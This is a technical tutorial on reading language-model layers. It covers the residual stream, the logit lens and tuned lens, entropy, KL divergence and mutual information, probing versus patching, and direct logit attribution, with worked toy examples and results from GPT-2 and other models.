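# Reading a language model's layers with the logit lens and mutual information

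## How a language model turns hidden states into predictions

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every candidate for the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It computes these probabilities through a few dozen layers of arithmetic, whose intermediate results are long lists of unlabeled numbers. Researchers have several tools for reading these numbers. The logit lens turns the intermediate result at any layer into a ranking of possible next tokens by applying the step that the model normally applies only at the end. Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures in bits how much information the numbers carry about a chosen concept, such as the text's topic or language.

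### From a prompt to hidden states

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which a competent model continues with "Seattle". Almost every current language model is a transformer, a design in which all layers have the same two-part structure. The model first cuts the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector for each one in a table, the embedding matrix, which has one row per token of the vocabulary. These vectors are long. Gaperon, the model under study in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. At this stage the vector at "of" encodes little more than the fact that the token is "of". (Older models also add the token's position here. Most newer ones, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, explain, bring position in during the attention step instead.)

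A language model keeps a vector for each position in the prompt, and each layer adds to that vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they call its value at one layer and position a hidden state.

The first part of a layer is attention, which moves information between positions. A layer contains many attention heads working side by side. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position i as a weighted sum over that position and all earlier ones:

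Attn(i) = Σⱼ≤ᵢ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W_OV

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, and W_OV is a learned matrix that extracts part of that vector and re-encodes it. To get the weights aᵢⱼ, the head computes a "query" vector from position i and a "key" vector from each position j, takes the dot product of the query with each key, then rescales the results and converts them into positive numbers that sum to 1. A head at "of" might put most of its weight on "Needle" and so copy information about the landmark into the stream at "of".

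The second part is a feed-forward network, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each number in it, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. Ferrando and colleagues also describe a popular interpretation of this step as a lookup, in which the first matrix holds patterns to match against the input and the second holds what to add to the stream when a pattern matches.

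Each part adds its output to what was already there:

x_mid = x + Attn(x)
x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The final hidden state is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of every attention head and MLP. Each component computes its output from the sum up to that point, so a change in layer 3 also changes what layer 20 contributes.

The hidden state at "of" also depends on the words before it, because each position can draw on everything before it and nothing after it. Only the last position therefore has access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* points out. A change to the state at "Needle" can affect later layers at "is", "in" and "of", but never at "The". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* traces the effect of a small change at one position on the final layer at that position and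 every later one. If "Seattle" turns up at "of" in layer 20, it may have been computed at "Needle" in an earlier layer and carried over by attention. In layer 5, "Seattle" may already be present two words to the left even if it is missing at "of".

Some recent models do not keep a single running total. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a stream made of several parallel vectors, which learned matrices mix at every layer. The smaller model of that series has 43 layers and four of these vectors, according to *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026). Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses what Kimi (2026) calls attention residuals. In the basic version, as *Depth Memory* (2026) defines it, each layer takes as input a weighted average of the embedding and the earlier layers' outputs, with learned weights, whereas a standard transformer adds them up. In *Kimi K3 Architecture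 Notes*, Raschka reports a small but consistent gain in quality for about 4% more training cost. In models like these, "the hidden state at layer 20" is ambiguous, so anyone reading it must first choose which vector to use.

### From the last hidden state to a probability

To predict the token after "of", the model applies three more operations to the final hidden state at "of". It does not use the top layer's hidden states at other positions for this prediction.

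The model first normalizes the vector to bring it to a standard size. Many current models divide it by the root mean square of its entries and then rescale each entry by a learned factor. An older variant, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean.

The model then multiplies the normalized state by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the state with a token's vector is that token's logit, or raw score. A state that points strongly in the direction of the "Seattle" vector gives "Seattle" a high logit.

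Finally the softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(token) = exp(logit of token) / Σ exp(logit of every token)

If a model's vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 5 for "Seattle", 3 for "Portland" and 1 for "Paris", their probabilities would be 87%, 12% and 2% after rounding. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three would not change them. The model then picks a token, appends it to the prompt, and repeats the computation to predict the next one.

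Because W_U is a linear map and the final state is a sum, one can split a logit into contributions from individual heads and MLPs. Normalization complicates the split because it divides by a number that depends on the whole vector. Ferrando and colleagues note that the split works only if one treats that number as a constant.

These three operations can be applied to a hidden state from any layer, not just the last. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore writes the output step as a function that accepts any layer's hidden state. The logit lens applies this function to an intermediate state, though the result is not necessarily meaningful.

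### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Information theory starts from surprise. Weissman (2024), in *Entropy, Relative Entropy, and Mutual Information*, defines the surprise of an outcome with probability p as log₂(1/p), so that a certain outcome has a surprise of 0 and a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. Entropy is the average surprise over all outcomes, and it measures how uncertain one is before looking:

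H(X) = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Three equally likely tokens have an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which is the maximum for three outcomes. The Seattle–Portland–Paris prediction above has an entropy of 0.64 bits, because one token has most of the probability.

KL divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes. It is the average extra surprise of someone who expects q when the truth is p:

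D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log₂(p(x)/q(x))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the readout from some middle layer gave each of the three cities a probability of one third. The divergence of the model's final prediction from that readout would be 0.95 bits. Swapping p and q would give 1.51 bits, so it helps to check which order a paper uses.

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another:

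I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The last term, the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Weissman equivalently defines mutual information as the KL divergence between the joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Mutual information is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if X and Y are independent. It is also symmetric, so knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y by as much as knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X.

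Now suppose the concept has a yes/no answer, such as whether a prompt is about a place in the United States, and the answer is "yes" for half of the prompts in a collection. A readout of the hidden state predicts the answer with 90% accuracy on both the "yes" prompts and the "no" prompts. How much information does the prediction provide about the concept?

Before the guess the uncertainty is 1 bit. After it, a 10% chance of error remains, and the entropy of a 10/90 split is

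H(0.1) = 0.1 · log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 · log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits

so the mutual information is 1 − H(0.1), or about 0.53 bits. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, uses the same set-up to describe a faulty disk drive that flips one stored bit in ten.

Accuracy and information are on different scales, so a readout with 90% accuracy on this balanced collection gives 0.53 bits, not the 0.9 or 0.8 that people tend to expect. A readout with 50% accuracy gives 0 bits, and one with 99% gives 0.92. A readout that is wrong 90% of the time also gives 0.53 bits, since one can reverse its answers. The information also depends on how balanced the collection is. If only one prompt in ten concerned the United States, a readout that always answered "no" would be 90% accurate but carry no information.

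All of these quantities are averages over a collection of prompts, so a figure in bits describes the concept and the readout on that collection and can't be calculated from the Space Needle prompt alone. The guess contains 0.53 bits of information about the concept, but the hidden state it came from may contain more, up to the full bit.

### Present, found, used

The readout in the example could be a probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from hidden states while leaving the model itself unchanged. Because a probe only reads hidden states, researchers who want to learn what a state does must intervene on it, which means changing the state and watching the output. In patching, they replace a hidden state with the one the model computed at the same place for a different input. In steering, they add a vector to the state to push the output in a chosen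 direction. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value.

The Space Needle is a standard test case for patching. In the experiment Zhang and colleagues describe, researchers added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which lowered the probability of "Seattle". They then restored hidden states from the undisturbed run, one layer and position at a time, and recorded how much of the lost probability each one brought back. The results pointed to early MLP layers at the landmark's name, and to attention later carrying the information to the last token.

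Suppose a probe on the state at "of" in layer 20 detects "place in the United States" with 90% accuracy on prompts outside its training set. This result doesn't support the conclusion that the model has computed which country the landmark is in by layer 20 and uses this to predict "Seattle". There are three separate claims here, and the evidence for them differs.

*The information is present* means that the mutual information between the concept and the hidden state is above zero. This doesn't depend on any particular decoder, so it can be true even if nobody has found a way to extract the information.

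The claim that a given readout finds a piece of information is about both a hidden state and a named decoder, such as a linear probe or the logit lens. Information can be present while a readout misses it. Imagine a state with two entries, each +1 or −1 at random, and a concept that is "yes" when the two signs agree. Together the entries give the full 1 bit of information about the concept, but either entry alone gives 0 bits. No straight line separates the "yes" cases from the "no" cases, so a linear probe cannot recover the concept reliably. In their survey of methods for measuring a model's uncertainty, Liang and colleagues similarly distinguish whether an observation contains enough information from how well an estimator recovers it. In their example, a small model kept giving the same wrong answer to a math question. The model looked certain from its answers, but its hidden state lay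 close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

*The model uses it.* This means that the information affects the output, which one can only show by intervening. The 90% probe shows that the information is present and that a probe can find it, but the layers above may not respond at all to the direction the probe picked out, which is why Zhang and colleagues write that "decodability is not causality". The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because the model may need layer 5's computation to predict "Seattle" even when a readout at that layer produces nonsense.

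## How the logit lens reads an intermediate layer

Suppose a researcher wants to read layer 20 at "of" in "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model runs as usual, and the researcher keeps a copy of the hidden state that layer 20 leaves behind. The rest takes four steps:

1. Take the hidden state h_l at layer l and the chosen position.
2. Apply the model's final normalization, including its learned factors.
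3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives one logit per token in the vocabulary.
4. Apply softmax to turn the logits into probabilities.

Wang (2025), in *LogitLens4LLMs*, writes this as a single formula, here in the notation of the previous section:

p_l = softmax(W_U · Norm(h_l))

The logit lens requires no training and doesn't change the model's forward pass. At the top layer, the formula gives exactly the model's own prediction, so comparing the two is a useful check on the code. If they differ, the code probably skips the normalization or applies it twice.

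The residual stream is a running total, so the final hidden state equals h_l plus everything that later layers add. The logit lens sets those additions to zero and computes what the model would then predict. In the real run, the later layers' additions are not zero and depend on h_l, so a reading at layer 20 is not a forecast of the output.

Each reading also applies to a single token position. At "Needle", the lens ranks candidates for the token after "Needle", so "is" would be a reasonable result. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe a workshop they ran for thirteen philosophy graduate students, several of whom found this confusing because they had expected a prediction only at the end of the prompt. The ranking often includes words related to the subject as well. In an example from the same paper, the lens reads the layer-20 state at "Tower" in a prompt about the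 Eiffel Tower and ranks "France" first and "Paris" third, although the sentence continues with "is".

### A model with three tokens

Take a model whose hidden states have two entries and whose vocabulary has three tokens. The unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "Rome" and (−1, −1) for "the". Leave out normalization for now. If the hidden state at some layer is h = (2, 0), the logits are the dot products

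Paris: 2·1 + 0·0 = 2
Rome: 2·0 + 0·1 = 0
the: 2·(−1) + 0·(−1) = −2

and softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. (These match the Seattle example in the previous section because the gaps between the logits are the same.)

"Rome" gets 12% even though the state has no component along the "Rome" vector, because its logit of 0 is higher than the −2 for "the". Softmax probabilities always sum to 1 over the vocabulary, so a token can get a fairly high probability just because other tokens have lower logits.

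### Why the normalization matters

If the state shrinks to (0.2, 0), it still points in the same direction, but without normalization the probabilities become 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, which is close to uniform. Root-mean-square normalization turns both (2, 0) and (0.2, 0) into (1.41, 0), so both states give probabilities of 0.77, 0.19 and 0.05.

Normalization matters in real models because hidden states grow with depth. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports average growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL, or roughly a factor of eight over its 48 layers. Without normalization, the lens would make early layers look more uncertain than late ones partly because their vectors are shorter.

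Normalization can change the ranking of tokens as well as their probabilities. For h = (2, 1), "Paris" ranks first without normalization. If the learned factors of the final normalization are 0.5 and 2 for the two entries, the normalized state is about (0.63, 1.26) and "Rome" ranks first. Subtracting the mean, as LayerNorm does, can also change the ranking. It turns (2, 0) into (1, −1), which moves "the" above "Rome".

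Sources differ in how they handle normalization. Zhang and colleagues leave it out of their equations for simplicity, while the 2020 blog post that named the method normalizes the states but reads them before applying the learned factors. Two plots labeled "logit lens" may therefore come from slightly different calculations.

### What to plot

A full reading contains one number per vocabulary token for every layer and position, far too many to print. The usual plot, as Lincroft and colleagues describe it, is a grid of layers and positions. Each cell shows the most probable token, and its color represents one number, such as a probability, a rank or an entropy. The choice of number can change what the plot appears to show. The table follows the three-token model through four layers, again without normalization, to a final prediction of "Rome". Its last column is the KL divergence D(final‖layer),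 which treats the final output as the true distribution.

| Layer | Hidden state | Top token | Rank of "Rome" | Probability of "Rome" | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0) | Paris | 2 | 0.33 | 1.57 | 0.68 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | Paris | 2 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 1.47 |
| 3 | (2, 1.9) | Paris | 2 | 0.47 | 1.01 | 0.20 |
| 4 | (2, 3) | Rome | 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0 |

Layer 3 closes most of the gap between "Rome" and the other city, leaving them almost tied. A plot of top tokens would not show this change, because "Rome" doesn't become the top token until layer 4.

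The rank of the final answer is more informative in a real vocabulary than in this one. If the answer climbs from 20,000th place to 5th, a reader who looks only at the top token may miss the climb. But rank ignores the size of the gaps between probabilities, so the rank column stays at 2 for three layers while the probability of "Rome" falls to 0.12 and then rises to 0.47. In GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a token in 500th place is in the top 1% but may still have a negligible probability. A plot can show the rank of either the model's final answer or the word that actually comes next in the text, and the two can differ.

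A token's probability reflects the gaps between logits, but it depends on every other token in the vocabulary and on the scale of the logits. Some plots color cells by the top token's raw logit, which is harder to compare between layers because only the gaps between logits affect the prediction.

Entropy can be computed without a target token, which makes it convenient but easy to misread. Low entropy means only that the probability is concentrated on a few tokens, which may be the wrong ones. Entropy is lowest at layer 2, for example, where the logit lens gives a wrong token high probability.

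KL divergence uses the whole distribution. Here it more than doubles from layer 1 to layer 2, because layer 2's readout concentrates its probability on "Paris". Tokens that the readout gives almost no probability can dominate the divergence. If the final output gives a token 50% and the readout gives it one in a billion, that token alone contributes more than 14 bits. The divergence only compares the readout with the model's own output, so a value of zero doesn't show whether that output is correct.

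### One word, several tokens

A vocabulary usually contains several tokens for the same word, such as versions with and without a leading space, capitalized or not, and sometimes in all capitals. Suppose the logit lens gives a probability of 0.25 to "Rome", 0.20 to "Paris" with a leading space, 0.08 to "Paris" without one, and 0.05 to the Spanish "París". "Rome" is the top token, even though the forms of "Paris" add up to 0.33.

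The remedy is to choose a set of tokens S that stand for the word and add up their probabilities:

p_l(S) = Σ p_l(w), over all tokens w in S

The sum here uses probabilities rather than logits because a sum of logits would depend on how many tokens the set contains and could fall when a variant with a negative logit is added.

Whether to include translations depends on the question. A sum over "water", "agua" and "Wasser" measures support for the concept in any of these languages. To find which language gets the most probability at an intermediate layer, a researcher needs a separate sum for each language and a rule for strings such as "Paris" that several languages share. In either case, it is wise to choose the set before looking at the readings and to compare it with an unrelated set of the same size, because a larger set collects more probability by chance.

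The logit lens is harder to use on words that the vocabulary splits into several tokens. Lincroft and colleagues note that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". A reading at one position can rank only the first token, which may also begin other words. One of their workshop participants tried the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer ranked "co" first, presumably as the start of "copilot". Adding up spelling variants wouldn't help here, because "co" could equally be the start of "coworker".

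### What the first readings of GPT-2 looked like

The name "logit lens" comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. In it, nostalgebraist applied the technique to the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, and took the main test passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. A comment under the post points to *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, which used essentially the same technique on another model a few months earlier.

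The readings converged gradually on the final prediction. They were often nonsense in the earliest layers, then became shallow guesses with, for example, the right part of speech, and then better guesses, though some passages skipped a stage. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top guess was first "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "175", it changed from "million" to a comma, but the correct answer was "billion". In most cases, the final top guess already ranked high by the middle layers.

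These plots show only a handful of passages. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) ran a 24-layer GPT-2 on 10,000 examples from Wikipedia text and recorded the layer at which the model's final prediction became the top-ranked token and stayed there. Although the gist may be present earlier, this happened only at the last layer for 34% of the examples, and in the last three layers for 58%.

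GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a reading taken before the first layer returns roughly the input token. More surprisingly, that token vanished from the readings after a single layer instead of fading slowly as the prediction took over. By the measure in the plots, the state after that layer already resembled the final output more than the input. nostalgebraist inferred that the model does not "keep the inputs around" and works mostly in terms of predictions.

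To see how GPT-2 copies a rare word, nostalgebraist tried a text whose first sentence explains that people sometimes use "plasma" for a state of matter. The second sentence begins "Other times, when people say", and the model correctly continued it with "plasma". In the logit lens readings at "say", the word ranked low until the last few layers.

Each layer computes its output only from the hidden states of the layer below, so if the model copied "plasma" from the earlier sentence, some hidden state at every intermediate layer must have contained the word's identity. The lens at "say" missed it, perhaps because attention had not yet copied the information from the first "plasma", or because the information was already at "say" in a form that W_U doesn't translate into the word.

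Readers of the post then found a problem with its plots of D(final‖layer). KL divergence, besides being asymmetric, doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so its values can't be treated as steps along a path, and the large drop between the input and the first layer didn't necessarily mean a long jump toward the output. At the suggestion of two commenters, nostalgebraist added plots of D(input‖layer), which roughly measure how probable each layer makes the input token. These plots still showed the jump, but it was far smaller. The input token often stayed at a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high among some 50,000 tokens, and the first "plasma" kept a strikingly high rank.

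The author guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later layers can copy them. Some tokens in the same plots don't fit this guess well. "G" and "PT" in "GPT" faded although they were new in the passage, and three commas in one passage behaved quite differently from one another. Another commenter did not find the jump surprising, reasoning that an embedding is a prediction from one word and the first layer brings in all the context at once.

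### Why the readings make sense at all

The training loss depends only on the final output, so nothing requires the state at layer 20 to be decodable with W_U. A model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotate its vectors by some arbitrary amount at each layer and undo the rotations later. The logit lens would then return gibberish, even though all the information would be present.

The 2020 post gives two reasons why real transformers might not do this. The first is residual connections. A layer computes x + f(x), so a layer that adds little passes its input on in the same coordinates. Rotating the whole stream would need a large and precise f.

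The other is weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Because of the squaring, one large change adds more to the penalty than many small changes with the same total. As a rough illustration, a change of size 1 in a single layer adds 1, while ten changes of size 0.1 add 10 · 0.01 = 0.1. Weight decay therefore favors moving toward the answer a little at a time, which leaves intermediate states partway there.

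Both are reasons to expect some readability, but neither guarantees it. By themselves, they would also lead us to expect the input token to fade slowly, which the post's results don't show. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the method works much less well on some other models, such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

### From whole states to single components

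A hidden state is a sum, so the same projection applies to each term. Direct logit attribution multiplies the output of one attention head or MLP by W_U to find how much it adds to a token's final logit. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, write the logit of a token w as

logit_w = Σ_l MLP_l · u_w + Σ_l Attn_l · u_w + x₀ · u_w

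where u_w is the token's vector in W_U, x₀ is the embedding at the position, and the normalization counts as a fixed factor.

Researchers usually trace the difference between two logits back to parts of the model, because comparing two tokens makes the question more precise. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small gives "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, a logit difference of 3.1. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues split each attention output by the position it came from and added up each position's contributions to this difference. Most of the preference for "has" came from the subject, "report", rather than the nearby plural "Impressionists".

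The problem with naming words this way is that by the middle layers, the vector at a position is a mixture of several words. In the paper's example, two positions add 10 and 4 to a logit. If "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, it contributes 10 · ½ + 4 · ¼ = 6. These proportions are estimates.

Attribution can mislead even when the arithmetic is exact. In the three-token model, suppose an early head adds (3, −1) and a later head adds (−1, 1), for a total of (2, 0). On the difference between "Paris" and "Rome", the early head scores +4 and the later one −2. If the later head is only removing part of what the early head added to the stream, the +4 overstates the early head's effect on the prediction.

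Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a case in GELU-4L, a small model with four layers. They tracked how much of one early head's output b remained in the residual stream a, using the ratio

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

which is 1 when all of b is there and 0 when none is. The ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and fell to 0.12 after the attention step of the third. Six of the eight heads in that layer added vectors pointing the other way, which together cancelled a median of 91% of the early head's output. When the researchers removed the early head's output from the input that these six heads copy from, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the heads were reacting to it.

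Janiak and colleagues then built prompts to exploit this. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model gives "bottom" a higher logit than "top", and direct logit attribution credits the early head with a sizable part of the difference. Yet the head's score stayed about the same when they replaced its input with input from unrelated text, using 300 random samples. The head raises "bottom" relative to "top" regardless of the prompt, and later heads mostly cancel the effect. Four other high-scoring heads passed the test because their contributions changed drastically with the input. The study covers one head in one very small model, but the test takes little compute, and Janiak and colleagues recommend running patching alongside attribution and trying prompts with different correct answers.

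### Reading the weights

One can go further and project vectors that don't depend on the prompt at all. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, the columns or rows of its second matrix:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ mᵢ · vᵢ

The prompt determines the weights mᵢ, while the value vectors vᵢ are the same for every input. Geva and colleagues multiplied value vectors by the unembedding matrix and looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens. For one vector in GPT-2, these included "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi". Adding mᵢ · vᵢ to the stream multiplies a token's unnormalized probability by exp(mᵢ · vᵢ · u_w), so a positive weight raises the scores of these food and drink words together. GPT-2 also allows small negative weights, which lower them.

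Because people are good at finding patterns in lists of words, the paper used random vectors as a baseline. Graduate students in language processing annotated 120 value vectors from GPT-2 and 160 from a model trained on Wikipedia, without seeing any context. They counted a pattern only if at least four of a vector's 30 tokens fitted it. They matched 37% of the tokens to a concept in GPT-2, against 16% for random vectors of similar size, and 55% against 23% in the Wikipedia model. The projection clearly picks up something, though most of the GPT-2 tokens still fitted no pattern. Whole MLP outputs were harder to read than single value vectors. In GPT-2, only 12% of their top tokens fitted a concept, excluding stopwords and punctuation.

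Geva and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect the output as their word lists suggest. They picked ten vectors with top tokens such as "safe" and "thank" and fixed their weights at a high value. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the text became somewhat less fluent.

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extends the projection to all of a transformer's main weight matrices. For an attention head, it places the embedding matrix on both sides of W_OV, the matrix that determines what the head copies. In GPT-2 this gives a table of 50,257 by 50,257 scores, about 2.5 billion. A high score for a pair (a, b) suggests that when the head attends to token a, it raises the logit of token b. In some of GPT-2 Medium's 384 heads, the top pairs concerned gender, geography or spelling.

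They chose those heads by hand, and the matching MLP vectors they display come from the roughly 5% of cases where the input and output sides shared at least 15 of their top 100 tokens. A comparison between models is better evidence. Dar and colleagues took two copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights and matched their layers by correlating the weights. After projection into the vocabulary, each layer tended to match the layer with the same number in the other copy. Without projection, the matching looked random. They also tried to feed one model's hidden states into another through the shared vocabulary, but this worked less reliably. Three of eleven runs reached about 70% accuracy on classifying film reviews, and the rest did no better than chance.

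Dar and colleagues apply normalization to hidden states but not to weights. They write that normalization is strictly part of the projection, but that omitting it for weights worked well in practice and simplified their analysis. Geva and colleagues tested this on value vectors and found that the top-30 lists with and without normalization overlapped by 64.5% on average, against about 0% for random vectors. Lists made without normalization therefore keep the general topic, but their exact order can't be trusted. Weights also show only what a component would add if it became active, so we have to run the model to find out whether it does at "of" in the Space Needle prompt.

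### Software

The method takes only a few lines of code, and most of the work is getting the right vectors. In the Python library TransformerLens, *ActivationCache* stores a run's intermediate results. Its function `accumulated_resid` returns the residual stream after successive layers, ready for the logit lens. `get_full_resid_decomposition` splits the stream into the contributions of individual heads and MLP neurons, and `logit_attrs` computes how much each contribution adds to a chosen token's logit.

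Some software merges the learned factors of the final normalization into W_U to save a step, which is a common source of error. The Tuned Lens package, which also includes a logit lens, applies the final normalization itself, so its tutorial turns off this merging when it loads a model through TransformerLens.

Wang's toolkit, LogitLens4LLMs, supports newer model families such as Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1. It captures the residual stream in the middle and at the end of each layer, captures the attention and MLP outputs separately, and draws the grids automatically. PatchLens requires no code. It runs in a browser, with the models on remote servers, and users can click a cell to see the full token ranking. They can also drag a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's, which patches that hidden state into the second run. Lincroft and colleagues dragged a hidden state at "Tower", for which the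 lens ranked "France" first, onto the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

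## Why the logit lens fails on some layers, and how the tuned lens corrects it

The logit lens multiplies the state at every layer by the same matrix, W_U, so it works only where a layer encodes tokens in roughly the directions that W_U uses. In the three-token model from the previous section, again without normalization, a middle layer might have the state (2, 0), which the lens decodes as "Paris". If the next layer rotates every vector by 90 degrees counterclockwise, the state becomes (0, 2), and the lens gives "Rome" a probability of 87%. The rotation loses no information, because a later layer can rotate the vectors back, here by adding (2, −2) to the state, and the model would still answer "Paris".

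| Content | State before the rotation | State after the rotation | Logit lens reading after the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | Rome |
| Rome | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | the |
| the | (−2, −2) | (2, −2) | Paris |

The reading is wrong in all three rows, so its accuracy is zero. But each wrong answer corresponds to a different right answer, so anyone who knows about the rotation can work out the right one. If the three contents are equally common, the reading provides all 1.58 bits of information about the content.

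Representational drift is a change between layers in the directions that encode the same content. The documentation for FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens* package mentions shifts and stretches as well as rotations. A shift adds the same vector to every state. If a layer adds (0, 3) for every prompt, (2, 0) becomes (2, 3) and the lens outputs "Rome", although the added vector contains no information about the prompt. A stretch multiplies some directions more than others. Tripling the second entry turns (2, 1) into (2, 3), which changes the lens's output from "Paris" to "Rome".

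### Failures on real models

In 2021, nostalgebraist found that the logit lens extracts little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. nostalgebraist also tried a variant that keeps the model's last layer and skips only the layers in between. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, by Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, this helps only partly. On a passage from the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, the variant's readings of GPT-Neo-2.7B make no sense before layer 21 of 32.

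The logit lens fails differently on BLOOM and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of their layers, the top token is often the one the model has just read instead of a plausible next one. A single plot can therefore show the input in some layers and a prediction in others.

Belrose and colleagues also measured whether the logit lens systematically favors some tokens. They averaged the lens's probability for each token over all positions in a large sample of text, did the same for the final output, and computed the KL divergence D(final‖lens) between the two averages. This bias is around 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, which means that for a typical token the model predicts, the lens's average probability is too low by a factor of 16 to 32. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B are only 0.0068 bits apart, even though the second model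 is 75 times the size of the first.

A bias this large makes it hard to interpret successive layers as a forecast that improves with more evidence. A good forecaster's probabilities don't move in a predictable direction, because the forecaster would already have made any change they could predict. If the lens gives commas too little probability in every middle layer, their probability will rise in later layers in almost any plot, and the rise isn't evidence that the model has only just computed where the sentence pauses.

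To look for drift directly, the researchers compared the covariance matrices of different layers. A covariance matrix records how much each entry of the hidden state varies across tokens, and which entries vary together. They used a similarity measure that ignores the overall size of the states:

sim(A, B) = Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / (‖A‖ · ‖B‖)

If the states at one layer vary only along the first axis, and a rotation moves that variation to the second, the similarity between the two layers is 0. In Pythia 12B, two entries with very high variance, which appear at layer 4, dominated the comparison until the researchers removed them. The similarity then declined smoothly with the distance between layers. Across models, the last layer often differed sharply from the ones before it, which is a problem for the logit lens because it reads every layer as if it were the last. But covariance can also change because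 a layer adds new content, so these plots don't prove that old content has moved.

### Training a translator for each layer

The tuned lens puts a learned affine map in front of the logit lens, with a separate map for each layer l:

TunedLens_l(h) = softmax(W_U · Norm(A_l · h + b_l))

Here A_l is a square matrix and b_l is a vector of the same length as the hidden state. Belrose and colleagues call the pair a translator. For the rotated layer in the toy model, the right translator has b = (0, 0) and a matrix with the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). This matrix turns (0, 2) back into (2, 0). To undo the shift of (0, 3), a translator needs b = (0, −3).

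Besides correcting for rotation, the translator can use the vector b_l to supply the average of what later layers add to the state. The logit lens sets these additions to zero, but in a real model their average may be far from zero. If the model relies on that average, a state without it is unlike the states W_U normally receives.

During training, the language model itself stays frozen, and only A_l and b_l change. The objective is

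minimize over A_l, b_l: the average of D(final‖TunedLens_l)

where "final" is the model's own output distribution for the same position. The word that actually comes next in the text plays no part in this objective.

Each translator starts with A_l leaving vectors unchanged and b_l at zero, so training begins from the logit lens. Where possible, the researchers trained on text from the validation set of the model's own pretraining data and evaluated on 16.4 million tokens from a separate part of it. Training runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. Training a full set of translators takes less than an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs.

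One could instead train a new unembedding matrix for every layer, but for the biggest GPT-2, each matrix would have about 80 million entries, compared with 2.6 million for A_l. Belrose and colleagues found that training the larger matrix took considerably more steps and often gave worse predictions in the end.

The tuned lens substantially reduced the bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B and gave sensible predictions in layers where the logit lens had failed. Low bias alone would be weak evidence that the lens works, because a lens that ignored the hidden state and always returned the model's average token frequencies would have no bias. The paper therefore also reports perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprise, in bits, of the token that comes next. For example, a prediction spread evenly over eight tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 8. In models of up to 20 billion parameters,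 perplexity was much lower with the tuned lens than with the logit lens, and it varied less between models of the same family.

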